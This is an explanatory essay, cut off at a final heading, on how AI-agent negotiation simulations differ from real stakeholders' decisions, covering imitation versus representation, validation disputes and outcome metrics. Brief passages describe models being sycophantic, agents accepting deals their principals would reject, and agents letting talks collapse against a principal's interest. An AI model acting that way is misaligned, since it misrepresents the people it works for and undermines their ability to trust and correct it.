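# Gaps between simulated negotiations among AI agents and the decisions real people make

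## Simulated negotiations and three ways they can differ from real decisions

In a simulated negotiation, AI agents play some or all of the parties. The agents take roles such as resident, regulator, buyer or factory owner, trade offers and arguments in ordinary language, and stop when they agree or run out of time. Policymakers have begun to use simulations of people to rehearse decisions, and some companies let agents negotiate real deals with their suppliers. The stakeholders in a real negotiation are the people and organisations with an interest in the decision. The agents may reach a different agreement from the one the stakeholders would have reached themselves, possibly one the stakeholders would reject.

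### How a simulated negotiation runs

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding tools and the code that connects them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among these tools, and describes agents as systems that pursue goals which users often state in plain language. A negotiating agent usually needs only a record of the talks so far and a way to make an offer.

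One model can play every party. The mayor and the factory manager differ only in the prompt, the text that the designer gives the model before each turn. Each prompt contains a persona (a written description of the person or role the agent plays) and private goals and limits that the other agents never see.

The simulation in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) has all the usual parts. It adapts a role-play used to teach negotiation, in which six parties argue over a large project such as an airport. One party proposes the project, another pays for it and holds a veto, and the rest include environmentalists and people whose work or living conditions the project may disturb. The parties must settle five issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible packages. Every agent reads the same project description, and each gets its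 own secret score sheet, worth at most 100 points, and a minimum score below which it should refuse a deal.

The proposer opens with its ideal package, and the agents then take 24 turns in total. On each turn, an agent receives its instructions and the six latest messages. It works in a private scratchpad, where it may estimate the other parties' priorities and sketch a plan for later, and then posts a public reply that supports an earlier package or proposes a new one. After the last turn, the proposer makes a final offer. The program adds up the scores without a vote by the agents, and the offer passes if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. About 55 of the 720 packages would pass.

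Some simulations don't use scores. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) gives each of five agents a private brief with ranked objectives and red lines, and allows 15 turns. On each turn, one agent picks one of five moves (support, oppose, concede, counter, exit) and adds a short reason. Every prompt includes a warning that an authority will decide anything still open after the last turn. A fixed rule then labels the outcome based on the last ten moves. For example, the outcome is a compromise if at least 30% of those moves are concessions and they come from two or more parties. "Agreement" can therefore mean a high enough total score or a pattern of moves near the end, depending on the simulation.

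Many simulations separate discussion from commitment. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), agents have one command for sending a message and others for making an offer, answering one or quitting. Their prompts also include tactics written by experts, such as opening aggressively. In *SoCRATES* (2026), a test of AI mediators, an agent writes down a private thought before it speaks, and may declare a final agreement only after the other side has accepted the exact terms. Deadlines can be based on time instead of the number of turns. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), each message uses up time as if it were spoken aloud at 150 words a minute.

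The designer usually also fixes what the talks are about. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) instructs its agents not to bring in any condition outside a set list of terms. Real parties often add new conditions as they negotiate.

### Imitating people and representing them

People use these agents for two quite different jobs.

One use of simulated negotiations is to imitate people, either to forecast how talks might go or to explore what would happen under different rules. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), for example, describes emergency officials who used simulated people to refine their procedures. Andric calls a model in this role a "sampler", which should reproduce the range of things people plausibly do, including conceding late, misjudging who has the upper hand, settling for a mediocre deal and sometimes failing to agree at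 all. A model that looks for the best move, which Andric calls a "solver", imitates most people poorly.

The other job is representation, in which an AI speaks or bargains for a particular real person on that person's instructions. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define representation as making an absent individual's preferences present in a decision through a proxy.

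Prompts for imitation and representation are worded differently. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) print one of each for discussions about how to divide a budget. For imitation, they instruct the agent to take part as the person in a character sketch. For representation, the agent first interviews someone about the budget. It must then attribute views to that person by name and never invent a view the person did not express. It "cannot accept or reject proposals on their behalf" and can at most predict that the person would probably be content.

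When an agent represents a real person, that person can object to what it does. On HABERMOLT, a public website where agents deliberate for their users, users can read, edit or withdraw what their agent wrote. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) contrast this with simulated populations, where the real people being simulated cannot see, sanction or correct what an agent does in their likeness.

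Firms that delegate bargaining go further and let the agent close the deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, cite Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. They judge an agent by whether it advances the interests of the firm it works for, and consider it irrelevant whether it bargains like a human. That seems right for procurement. A buyer who always gives in on Friday afternoons has no reason to want an agent that does the same, but a forecaster simulating that buyer needs the simulation to include the habit.

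### Reservation value, zone of possible agreement and fallback

An invented example will illustrate the remaining ideas. A cold spell leaves a region short of electricity, so the local utility has to cut demand by 20 megawatts every evening for a week. Only two customers, a glass factory and the town around it, are big enough to help. The utility will accept any split between them that adds up to 20 megawatts. If the three cannot agree by Friday, the regulator will impose rolling blackouts on everyone.

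The blackouts are the fallback if talks fail. Negotiation textbooks call a party's best option in that case its BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The fallback sets each party's reservation value, the worst terms that party would accept. A sudden blackout could ruin the factory's furnace, so the factory's owner would give up as much as 14 megawatts on a schedule to avoid one, but would risk the blackouts rather than give up more. The town can free up as much as 10 megawatts by dimming street lights, closing the swimming pool and asking households to turn down the heating.

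The town will supply no more than 10 megawatts, so the factory has to supply at least 10. The factory will supply no more than 14, so any split in which it supplies between 10 and 14 is better for both than the blackouts. That range is the zone of possible agreement. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations* gives a salary example. A candidate who wants at least $70,000 and an employer who will pay up to $75,000 can settle anywhere between the two figures. If the employer will pay no more than $65,000, the zone is empty and both do better elsewhere.

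The zone depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose the regulator says that the blackouts would spare industrial sites. The owner now has little to fear from failure and offers 6 megawatts at most. With the town's 10, that makes 16, four short of the 20 needed, and negotiating skill can't close the gap. Adding another issue might help. If the utility pays for lost output and gives a day's notice, the owner might go back up to 12. When a negotiation covers several issues, a reservation value is a package of terms rather than a single number, according to the programme's *reservation price* entry.

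Negotiators can err by accepting a deal that is worse than their fallback, which the Harvard programme calls the agreement trap, or by refusing one that is better. A simulation can also go wrong because somebody has to write the reservation value into the prompt. Abdelnabi and colleagues enter it as a score, and Andric enters it as red lines. The real person may never have put that limit into words, and may change it when something like the weather forecast changes.

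### The three gaps

Under the original threat of blackouts for everyone, agents could play the factory, the town and the utility while the real parties hold their own talks.

The real talks take two evenings. The factory's manager walks out once, the mayor brings up an old quarrel about lorries, and they settle shortly before midnight with the factory giving up 12 megawatts. The agents exchange a few polite paragraphs, concede in even steps and also settle on 12 megawatts, a result everyone concerned would sign. This is a behaviour gap, a difference between how agents and people act during a negotiation, and here it does no harm to the result. Jarrett and colleagues argue that requiring a representative to copy a person's every utterance is asking too much, because much of what people say, and how they say it, does not affect the decision.

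Now suppose the transcripts look alike. The agents open where people open, get angry about the same things and concede at roughly the same moments. But over many runs the agents tend to settle on 13 megawatts for the factory, while the real parties would tend to settle on 11 if they could repeat their week. Both figures lie inside the zone, so both sides would sign either. This is an outcome gap, a difference between the results that agents and people reach in the same negotiation. The gap can also be larger, with the agents perhaps reaching a deal where the real parties would have ended in blackouts.

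Agents that responded exactly as people do in every situation would also produce the same results on average, so a gap in average outcomes always comes from some difference in behaviour. But that difference can be too small to notice in any single message. Jarrett and colleagues warn that slight mismatches compound as a conversation goes on, so matching people one remark at a time is too weak a test as well as too strict a one. If one simulated run ends at 13 and one real meeting ends at 11, the difference may just be luck, which is why researchers' formulas for this gap compare many runs.

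The approval gap is the difference between what the agents accept and what the people they represent accept. Suppose this time that the agents bargain just as the factory's manager and the mayor would, and reach the same 12 megawatts. The factory's owner, who took no part in the talks, reads the terms and rejects them. The agreement has failed ratification, which is negotiators' term for a binding yes or no on a finished agreement. Perhaps a large order has to ship on Thursday and nobody put it in the brief, or perhaps the owner would accept 12 megawatts only if the shopping centre across the road turned off its signs, and the shopping centre was not on the list of negotiable terms.

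The owner might even refuse a deal that is better than the blackouts in every respect. Anthis and colleagues point to research on organisations that separates how fair people find a procedure from how fair they find its result, and an owner who learns of a settlement by email may object to the procedure alone. An agent can also reject a deal that the owner would accept. If it holds out for 11 megawatts and lets the talks collapse, it may turn down an offer of 13 that the owner would have been relieved to take.

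These differences can be hard to measure when an agent only imitates a persona. A persona such as "owner of a mid-sized glassworks" may not describe any living person, so there is nobody to ask until someone names the real stakeholders.

### Why approval matters most for a decision

Which gap matters depends on what the simulation is used for. A journalist who wants to know whether the talks will fail should worry about the outcome gap, and can ignore approval by anyone outside the talks unless the deal needs their signature. The utility, by contrast, needs 20 megawatts on Monday evening, and will get them only if the real factory and the real town do what the agreement requires.

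An agent gives the utility very little assurance of that, partly because it bears no consequences. Liang and Xu distinguish a firm's economic patience, which is what delay actually costs it, from the strategic patience that the firm writes into its agent's prompt. A human owner feels the cost of delay as the furnace cools, but the agent has only the patience in its prompt, which whoever writes the prompt can set to any level.

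The agent also has no real constituents, even if a designer writes "you answer to a town council" into its persona. A mayor who gives away 10 megawatts has to defend the closed swimming pool to the council and at the next election, and the manager has to explain the lost shifts to the workforce. These pressures limit what real negotiators can concede. They also make promises more credible, because the other side knows the negotiator would face consequences for breaking them.

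The agent also cannot bind anyone by its own authority. When an agent closes a real contract, as in procurement, the firm that authorised it is bound by the contract and pays for any mistakes. In the power-cut case, nobody has given an agent the authority to bind the households.

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) applies the argument to government. It distinguishes the subjects of a process, whose behaviour others observe and model, from participants, whose knowledge and priorities shape it. A simulation can turn the town's residents into subjects without anyone having decided that it should. If the result does harm, the developer, the office that commissioned the work and the official who relied on it can each blame the others, and the residents have no clear way to complain. The paper also warns that even an output everyone regards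 as provisional can gain authority once it enters a policy record. For example, the agents' 12 megawatts could become the baseline, and the factory's owner could then seem difficult for objecting to it.

This objection would remain even if the forecast were perfectly accurate, because the utility cannot enforce a forecast that the owner will accept 12 megawatts.

Approval also has weaknesses as a test. An owner might tick "acceptable" on a questionnaire but refuse to sign, because only signing means giving up 12 megawatts a night. Refusal is also weak evidence that the agents bargained badly, since people sometimes turn down deals that are better than their fallback. The owner may be making that mistake, but the decision is still the owner's, and the utility will have to negotiate again.

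## Three views of what simulated negotiations can be used for

If the utility expects another cold spell next winter, its planners could run the talks several hundred times with simulated parties and use the results as a guide. They could instead wait to use such results in the decision until the town and the factory had helped build and check the simulation. Or they could drop the invented personas and ask the mayor and the factory's owner to each brief their own agent. Each approach has defenders, but few of them write about bargaining in particular. Most of their evidence comes from surveys, experiments and simulated social networks, so some of it applies to negotiation better than the rest.

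### Simulated people as a research and planning tool

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the fullest case for simulation. They want language models to produce data that researchers can treat as if it came from human subjects. Real subjects cost money, representative samples are hard to recruit, and nobody can test a national policy on a country and then undo it. Anthis, Liu and colleagues think simulations accurate enough to avoid these problems are within reach.

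Their confidence rests partly on other researchers' test of whether models could predict how people responded in 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers measured the correlation between the predicted and real effects, or how closely the two rose and fell together, and adjusted it for measurement error. GPT-4 scored 0.91, ordinary people making the same predictions scored 0.84, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.82. Two versions of the older GPT-3 scored 0.25 and −0.09. Another team interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

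The authors list five faults in current simulations and consider all of them tractable. One is that the outputs vary too little. In a game that shows this, each player requests between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while the models almost always chose 19 or 20. Another fault is that models misrepresent particular groups, sometimes because developers have trained them to avoid stereotypes. For example, a model that portrays half of chief executives as women will be wrong about the Fortune 500, where about 90% are men.

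For a negotiation, the most worrying fault is sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. Developers train models to be helpful assistants, which makes them soft opponents. GPT-4 trusted other players more than people do, and a plain instruction to trust the other player raised its trust further, though it doesn't do so in people. To counter this, a designer can ask the model to forecast, as an outside expert, what the factory's owner will do, instead of telling it to be the owner. Designers can also write richer prompts, which might include the person's earlier emails and posts, or train the model further on data from human experiments.

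The last two faults are more fundamental. A model may reach the right answer by a process unlike any human one, and it may fail outside the situations researchers have already studied. For these faults, Anthis and colleagues mostly propose further research: better theories of what models are doing, tests on data newer than the model, and predictions that researchers register publicly before the human results come in.

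For now they recommend modest uses. A researcher can try a study on simulated subjects first to find its weak points, or use them to look for ideas, since a false lead at that stage does little harm. Simulations would replace whole studies only later, as the faults diminish, including trials of large policies that nobody could run on real people. The utility could already benefit from the modest uses. If a simulated owner complained that the shopping centre had kept its signs lit, the planners could ask the real owner about it, even if most runs never produced the complaint.

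Companies can check simulated shoppers cheaply against the human panels they already run. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. The team, from Colgate-Palmolive and the firm PyMC Labs, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both long since overtaken by newer models, each respondent's age, income and other details. They then showed the models the same product slide and asked the same question.

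When the models had to reply with a number, they usually gave a 3, while most people had given a 4 or a 5. So the team let the models reply in a sentence or two and converted the words into a rating. Software turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to five reference sentences, one for each rating. A reply between "likely" and "very likely" counted partly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

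The headline result, 90% of human test–retest reliability, describes how well the simulation ordered 57 products by appeal, not how many people's answers it predicted correctly. Human panels are noisy, so the team first measured how well one group of people matches another. They randomly split each survey's respondents in half, correlated the two halves' average product ratings, and repeated this 2,000 times. The average correlation is the human ceiling, the most that anyone can expect of a simulator. They then correlated the simulated averages with those of one human half and divided the result by the ceiling. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the raw correlation for GPT-4o as 0.724, which puts the ceiling at about 0.8, since 0.724 ÷ 0.8 is roughly 0.9. The result also concerns only what people said they would buy, because the study did not track purchases.

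Some details in the paper weaken the case for using the method elsewhere. The team adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these same 57 surveys. When they withheld the respondents' personal details from Gemini, the spread of ratings came closer to the human one (0.91, up from 0.80, on a scale where 1 means identical), but the score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%. A simulated panel can therefore match the spread of human ratings closely and still be a poor guide to which option people prefer, which is what a negotiator needs to know. Maier and colleagues suspect that the method works for toothpaste because people discuss such products so much online, and they expect it to work less well where there is little training text. Glassworks furnace schedules are one such subject, since few owners post about them.

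The faults on the 2025 list still appear in newer tests. Popular AI reports that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, compared synthetic respondents with real ones in September 2026 and found frequent errors, which were especially large for some demographic groups. In a 2026 study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions, synthetic consumers agreed with real ones on about 79% of brand choices, but they were too positive about brands and too much like one another. Anthis and colleagues themselves qualify the 91% from the 70 experiments, noting that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the results that people failed to guess, which are the ones a researcher would most want to predict.

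The shoppers, the interviewees and the subjects of the 70 experiments were simulated one at a time, but in a simulated negotiation each agent's reply becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so the slight mismatches that Jarrett and colleagues warn about can compound.

### Simulation only under strict conditions

Luo and colleagues also see enormous potential in simulation, but they doubt that anyone can tell a good one from a bad one in time. People learn to trust ordinary forecasting models when their predictions come true. A policy simulation predicts what would happen under several policies, but the government adopts only one, so nobody observes the outcomes of the others. If simulated talks lead the utility to offer the factory payment for lost output, and the factory agrees, the planners still don't know whether it would have agreed without payment. Statisticians have methods for handling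 some kinds of missing outcomes, but Luo and colleagues argue that these methods fail here or don't apply.

Many researchers skip even the checks that are possible. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that add language models to agent-based modelling, an older technique in which researchers simulate many interacting individuals and look for the patterns that result. They ask for operational validity, meaning that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its stated purpose. To show this, researchers need more than one run and human data on the thing they want to explain. Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on judgements that the output looked right, and 22 used such judgements as their main evidence. Some of the judges were themselves language models. Most studies relied on a single run.

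One person did all the coding for the review, and its search ended in March 2025, so its exact counts should be read with some caution. Later papers make the same complaint. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes validation methods as "nascent", and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness checks before researchers make such claims.

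Larooij and Törnberg also find that researchers often check the wrong thing when they validate simulations. Realistic simulated posts, for example, are weak evidence that a simulation shows how a platform's algorithm changes what people share. Similarly, a transcript that a veteran negotiator finds lifelike is weak evidence that real people would reach the same deal. Even a good match with human results can mislead, because a model's training text includes the social science literature. One study in the review had agents play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Hundreds of papers describe how people play this game, so an agent that plays the same way may only be repeating what those papers report.

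Cost explains why some researchers run a simulation only once. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simple simulation, with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to a model, costs $5 on the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025 and $100 on a stronger one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times over, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The paper gives the larger figure as half a million, which doesn't match its own prices.) Simulated negotiations need far fewer calls. The six-party airport role-play takes about 26, so cost doesn't explain why a team would run such a game only once.

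Accurate simulations could also be misused. A simulation of the crowd at a large event could help officials improve an evacuation plan, but an attacker could use it to plan the most damage. A simulation of how immigrants respond to policy could be used to improve the services they receive, or by a hostile government to find the harshest way to deport them. Luo and colleagues call this the dual-use problem. Bargaining has a milder form of it. If the utility can simulate what the town would accept, it also learns how little it can get away with offering, and a better simulation gives the side that owns it a greater advantage.

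Historical data about marginalised groups is partly a record of discrimination, so a simulation can fit the data well and carry the discrimination forward, and more data of the same kind won't help. Luo and colleagues therefore set three preconditions for using simulations of whole populations in consequential decisions, to stop officials from treating simulations of these groups as neutral technical findings. Builders must check the simulations against what members of the group report, gather the tuning data together with those members, and disclose which differences within the group the model can't capture. Luo and colleagues would otherwise give the simulations no significant role, and they say builders who can't meet these conditions should leave the group out and state this prominently in the policy record.

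They would also forbid simulating a population without its participation, which must involve more than commenting on the finished output. Residents should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. Where the output differs from the residents' own account, the builders should treat the difference as an error in the model. Before anyone bases a recommendation on the results, residents should receive them in plain language and have a formal way to contest them.

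The last precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and the commissioner should not control the validation. Anyone the decision affects needs a way to challenge it. American discrimination law offers remedies only when somebody can trace a decision to an identifiable actor, which undisclosed design choices prevent. Luo and colleagues want developers to publish reports on how they built and checked each simulation, and to update them as officials use it for new purposes. They think even voluntary rules could work while the field is small. They also warn that the effects of one visible failure can last. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American support for nuclear power took more than forty years to recover.

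Officials will make decisions with or without a simulation, though, and the alternatives rarely face this much scrutiny. Consultants also predict the effects of policies that nobody will try, and no one asks residents to help design their memos. Anthis and colleagues (2025) suggest partly addressing the lack of observed outcomes by testing pieces of a large simulation in human studies small enough to run. Researchers can't replay the crisis, but they could test whether real factory managers respond to an offer of compensation as simulated ones do.

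The participation rule requires residents to spend evenings helping to design, check and interpret the simulation, but the utility could use the same evenings to ask them what they would accept. The rule also assumes that residents know how they would behave, and the doubt about shoppers' stated intentions applies to them too. A government that wants to use a simulation against immigrants is also unlikely to follow voluntary rules.

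The two camps are closer on present uses than their titles suggest. Larooij and Törnberg concede that simulations may be most productive in early theorising, as a source of ideas. Anthis and colleagues recommend roughly the same use today. The two camps disagree about whether the field will progress much beyond this.

### Agents that amplify identifiable people

A planner who wants to know what the factory's owner would accept can also ask the owner. Low and colleagues, who built the HABERMOLT website, want agents to start from a real person. They see drawbacks in two older approaches. AI mediators can help large groups find common ground, but everyone still has to read, write and come back, so human attention limits how many can take part. Simulated populations avoid this limit, but they include no real people. On HABERMOLT, an agent interviews its user and then takes part while the user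 is away. To prompt corrections, a weekly email shows each user the action that a language model rates as most likely to have misrepresented them.

In their 2026 study of "pluralistic agents", Anthis and colleagues describe an AI agent that represents a person as "an amplifier of human input rather than a replacement". Their case is strongest where people can't realistically take part themselves. Nobody has time to join hundreds of discussions and learn the technical background to each, and companies and governments can't show the public all the private information that a decision depends on. An agent could handle all of this on a person's behalf. Anthis and colleagues compare it to a personal lawyer, who works for one client's interests.

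Jacy Reese Anthis led both the 2026 study and the 2025 paper in favour of simulation, so the two positions are compatible. A researcher can simulate people when exploring a question and still represent the real people when making a decision. The 2026 study does some of both. The team developed its system on simulated personas, and says it did not intend them as accurate forecasts of human behaviour.

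Representation would help in the power-cut talks because the owner's agent would know about the large order due on Thursday, if the owner had mentioned it, and the owner could object to the terms before anyone relied on them. It would also meet part of the demand that people take part in any process that models them.

But a right to correct an agent protects only those who use it, and of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through agents hosted on HABERMOLT, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been content, or they may never have looked. People may also prefer to speak for themselves, as most participants in the pluralistic-agents study did. Deliberation is also supposed to change people's minds as well as record their opinions, and Low and colleagues concede that on their site the person is absent from the stage where most of the exchange happens.

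Bargaining adds difficulties that a discussion website doesn't have. HABERMOLT's users can change an opinion at any time, and the site then updates the group's statement. A signed contract doesn't reopen when a party reads it late, so people in a negotiation have to inspect the agreement before they commit to it, as they do in ratification. An agent also bargains better if it knows its client's reservation value, but an owner who tells an agent on the utility's own platform that the factory could give up 14 megawatts may be giving the utility the most valuable fact in the talks.

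Representation can't replace forecasting either. Planners who want to rehearse next winter's talks in private can't use the owner's agent, and many households will never brief one. To simulate these parties, planners have to rely on imitation, despite its faults.

### The facts in dispute

Part of this argument is about authority, and no experiment will settle it. Luo and colleagues would want a named person to answer for the decision even if every simulated forecast came true. Much of the rest of the argument depends on facts researchers can measure.

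The case for simulation rests mainly on evidence from people who answered survey questions alone. That evidence would apply to negotiations if simulated parties stalled, conceded and walked away about as often as real ones, and reached similar deals. If agents are so agreeable that they reach deals where people would not, good survey results are little help to the utility.

Optimists and critics also disagree about whether the errors will shrink. Anthis and colleagues can cite the improvement in scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as evidence that they will. Larooij and Törnberg argue that the complexity that makes language models lifelike also makes them hard to calibrate. Models have improved greatly since both papers appeared, so researchers can now test old and new models against the same human data, with and without personal details, to see which prediction was right.

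It is harder to find out whether a simulation that is accurate in cases researchers can check is also accurate in cases they can't. They could tune a simulation on one kind of dispute, such as wage talks, and then test it on another whose outcome they know but the model had no access to. Repeated success would weaken the argument from unobserved policies but never fully remove it, because the next policy might differ in some way nobody had tested.

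Representation depends on whether people approve what their agents agree to, and on whether they check it closely enough for their approval to be informed. HABERMOLT's low revision rate can't show that users gave informed approval, because satisfied users and inattentive users both make few revisions. With users' consent, a researcher could insert errors into some of the agents' statements and count how many users notice.

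## Measuring the gap in outcomes and in approval

A researcher could test whether an agent can stand in for the factory's owner by recording the owner in real talks, giving the agent the same history before each turn, and checking how likely the agent was to reply as the owner did. Jarrett and colleagues use the term "digital clone" for an agent that matches the person it represents in every possible situation. They train their agents towards this goal, but argue that it is both too strict and too weak as a test of the finished agent.

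### Comparing results instead of words

The clone test is too strict because it penalises differences that don't affect the decision. The owner might write "Twelve, and that's generous" where the agent would write "We can offer 12 megawatts". If the town and the utility would respond to both messages in the same way, the difference doesn't matter. Ideally a researcher would compare only the parts of a message that affect the decision, but it is seldom clear which those are.

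In one example from the paper, a participant in a debate about a wealth tax backed the tax but warned that rich people would leave if it were too severe. The team's two trained models each wrote on this person's behalf, and neither copied the participant's wording. The larger model gave the same warning in fewer words. The smaller one left out the warning and wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances well.

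The test is too weak because the researcher puts the agent back into the owner's real history before every turn, so small errors can't compound. In a simulation, if the agent concedes slightly too soon on turn 3, the town asks for more on turn 4, and by turn 10 the agent may face an offer that the owner would never have received.

Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare what each participant gets out of the decision. A good representative is one that leaves everyone's expected payoff the same as if the real person had taken part. In symbols, they measure

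max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π, τ] )

Here π\* is how the real people behave, π is the behaviour once agents have replaced some or all of them, and τ is the decision process, such as a set of negotiating rules. Each run of the process ends in an outcome ω, and Q(ω) is what that outcome is worth to each participant. E is the average over many runs, and L measures how far apart the two averages are. Taking the maximum means judging the agents by their worst result across all the processes and payoffs the researcher cares about. The paper calls this measure "representativity", although a lower number is better and zero is perfect.

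To test this, the team used records of 1,662 episodes in which British groups of three to five people tried to agree on a joint statement about a political question. The episodes involved 2,290 participants. In each episode, everyone wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement from the opinions, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The team trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), to write a given person's critique based on that person's opinion on the question and what they had written in other debates. The team used 1,332 episodes for training and the other 330, which involved different people and questions, for testing.

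In the test, the team replaced either one person's critique or the whole group's with model-written critiques, and had the mediator revise the draft again. Critiques from untrained models significantly lowered the participants' payoffs, while critiques from the trained models lowered them little or not at all. A separate language model also compared each new statement with the one based on real critiques. By this measure, the untrained 1-billion-parameter model fell 13% short of the ceiling when it replaced one critique and 30% short when it replaced them all.

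The smaller shortfall is probably due more to the mediator than to the agents. The team noticed that the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques, and almost any stand-in looks adequate when the process ignores unusual input. A poor stand-in would matter more in the power-cut talks, because the factory alone can block a deal.

The experiment also measured predicted approval rather than actual approval. Another model generated the payoffs by predicting how much each participant would agree with a statement, and nobody showed the new statements to the participants. The agents wrote only the critiques, so the mediator still had access to everyone's real opinions. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement by the people themselves would be the strongest evidence.

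Their experiment averages the payoff differences over the people whom agents replaced, which can hide one person's loss. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse a mathematical model in which this happens. Each agent combines what its user has revealed with a guess about people in general, and the decision is the average of the agents' positions. A person's preference loss is the squared distance between the decision and what that person wanted.

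Suppose the owner wants the factory to give up 10 megawatts, the town wants 14, and the AI's general guess is 13. If both speak for themselves, they meet at 12, and each has a loss of 2² = 4. Now suppose the town tells its agent everything, while the owner says so little that the owner's agent gives equal weight to the owner's wishes and the general guess. That agent asks for 11.5, and the decision moves to 12.75. The owner's loss rises to about 7.6, the town's falls to about 1.6, and the total rises from 8 to about 9. Chen and colleagues prove that agents never reduce the total preference loss below its level under direct participation, but can move the decision closer to what one member wants. A study of representatives should therefore report the result for each party as well as the average.

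### Total variation distance

Most negotiations have no agreed payoff scale, so comparing the terms themselves is often easier. Suppose the utility sets up a compensation fund as part of the deal. The agents give 50% of it to the factory for lost output, 30% to households as rebates, and 20% to emergency heating for elderly residents. Real negotiators with the same briefs choose 40%, 35%, and 25%.

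Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. The differences here are 10, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 20, so the distance is 10 points. The sum is halved because it includes each moved point twice, once as a loss for one item and once as a gain for another. Someone would have to move 10% of the fund to turn one allocation into the other. The 13 and 11 megawatts from the earlier example are also 10 points apart, because the factory supplies 65% of the 20 megawatts in one case and 55% in the other.

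The same calculation works on an outcome distribution. If 50% of simulated talks end in an early deal, 30% in a late deal and 20% in blackouts, and the human figures are 40%, 35% and 25%, the distance is again 10 points. This version is closely related to Jarrett and colleagues' formula. If the researcher keeps the process fixed and allows any payoff between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference in a participant's average payoff equals the total variation distance. The difference is largest when the participant gets 1 from every ending that the agents reach more often than people do, and 0 from all the others.

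Total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If people always settle on 12 megawatts, the distance is 100 points whether the agents always settle on 13 or always on 14, because none of the outcomes match in either case. Earth mover's distance measures how far the agents' results would have to shift to match the people's, so it gives 1 megawatt for 13 and 2 for 14. It suits quantities such as megawatts, while total variation suits categories with no natural order, such as the three uses of the fund.

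### Baselines and the human ceiling

Whether 10 points is a large gap depends partly on how well a trivial guess would have done. Someone who knew nothing about the talks might have guessed that the fund would be split into three equal parts. That guess is 8.3 points from the human allocation, so in this example it was more accurate than the simulation.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a score for how well models predict the spread of answers in a group of people. It divides the model's total variation distance by that of an even spread over all the answers, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even spread scores 0, and the simulated fund would score −20. (For stability, SimBench averages the even spread's distance over a whole dataset.) Of the 45 models tested, the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8,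 and ten scored below zero. SimBench contains only single questions that people answered without talking to anyone, so it doesn't measure how well the same models would predict negotiated outcomes.

A tougher baseline for a simulated negotiation is to describe the whole situation to one model and ask it how the talks will end. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) made this comparison for forecasts of AI policy, and a single prompt with concrete precedents beat a set of role-played agents in all three model families. Planners who only want a forecast should therefore check that simulated talks predict the outcome better than one model asked directly.

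The other end of the scale is the human ceiling, which Maier and colleagues estimated for shoppers by comparing two halves of each human panel. This ceiling is low when there are only a few negotiations to compare. Suppose the true human rates of early deals, late deals and blackouts are 40%, 35% and 25%. Two sets of 20 human negotiations would then differ by an average of about 18 points by chance alone. With 200 negotiations in each set, the average difference falls to about 6 points. A 10-point gap between agents and 20 human groups is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents match people. Adding simulated runs does not fix this, because the human results stay just as noisy.

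For predictions about individuals, researchers can find the ceiling on accuracy by asking the same people twice. If an owner gives the same verdict on a draft deal 80% of the time when asked again two weeks later, an agent that predicts the verdict correctly 68% of the time reaches 85% of the ceiling. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes digital twins that reached 88% by a similar measure in experiments from behavioural economics. Researchers should also report the raw accuracy, because the ceiling is easier to approach when people are less consistent. In the example above, the agent reaches 85% of the ceiling but still gives the utility the wrong verdict 32% of the time.

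### Two kinds of approval error

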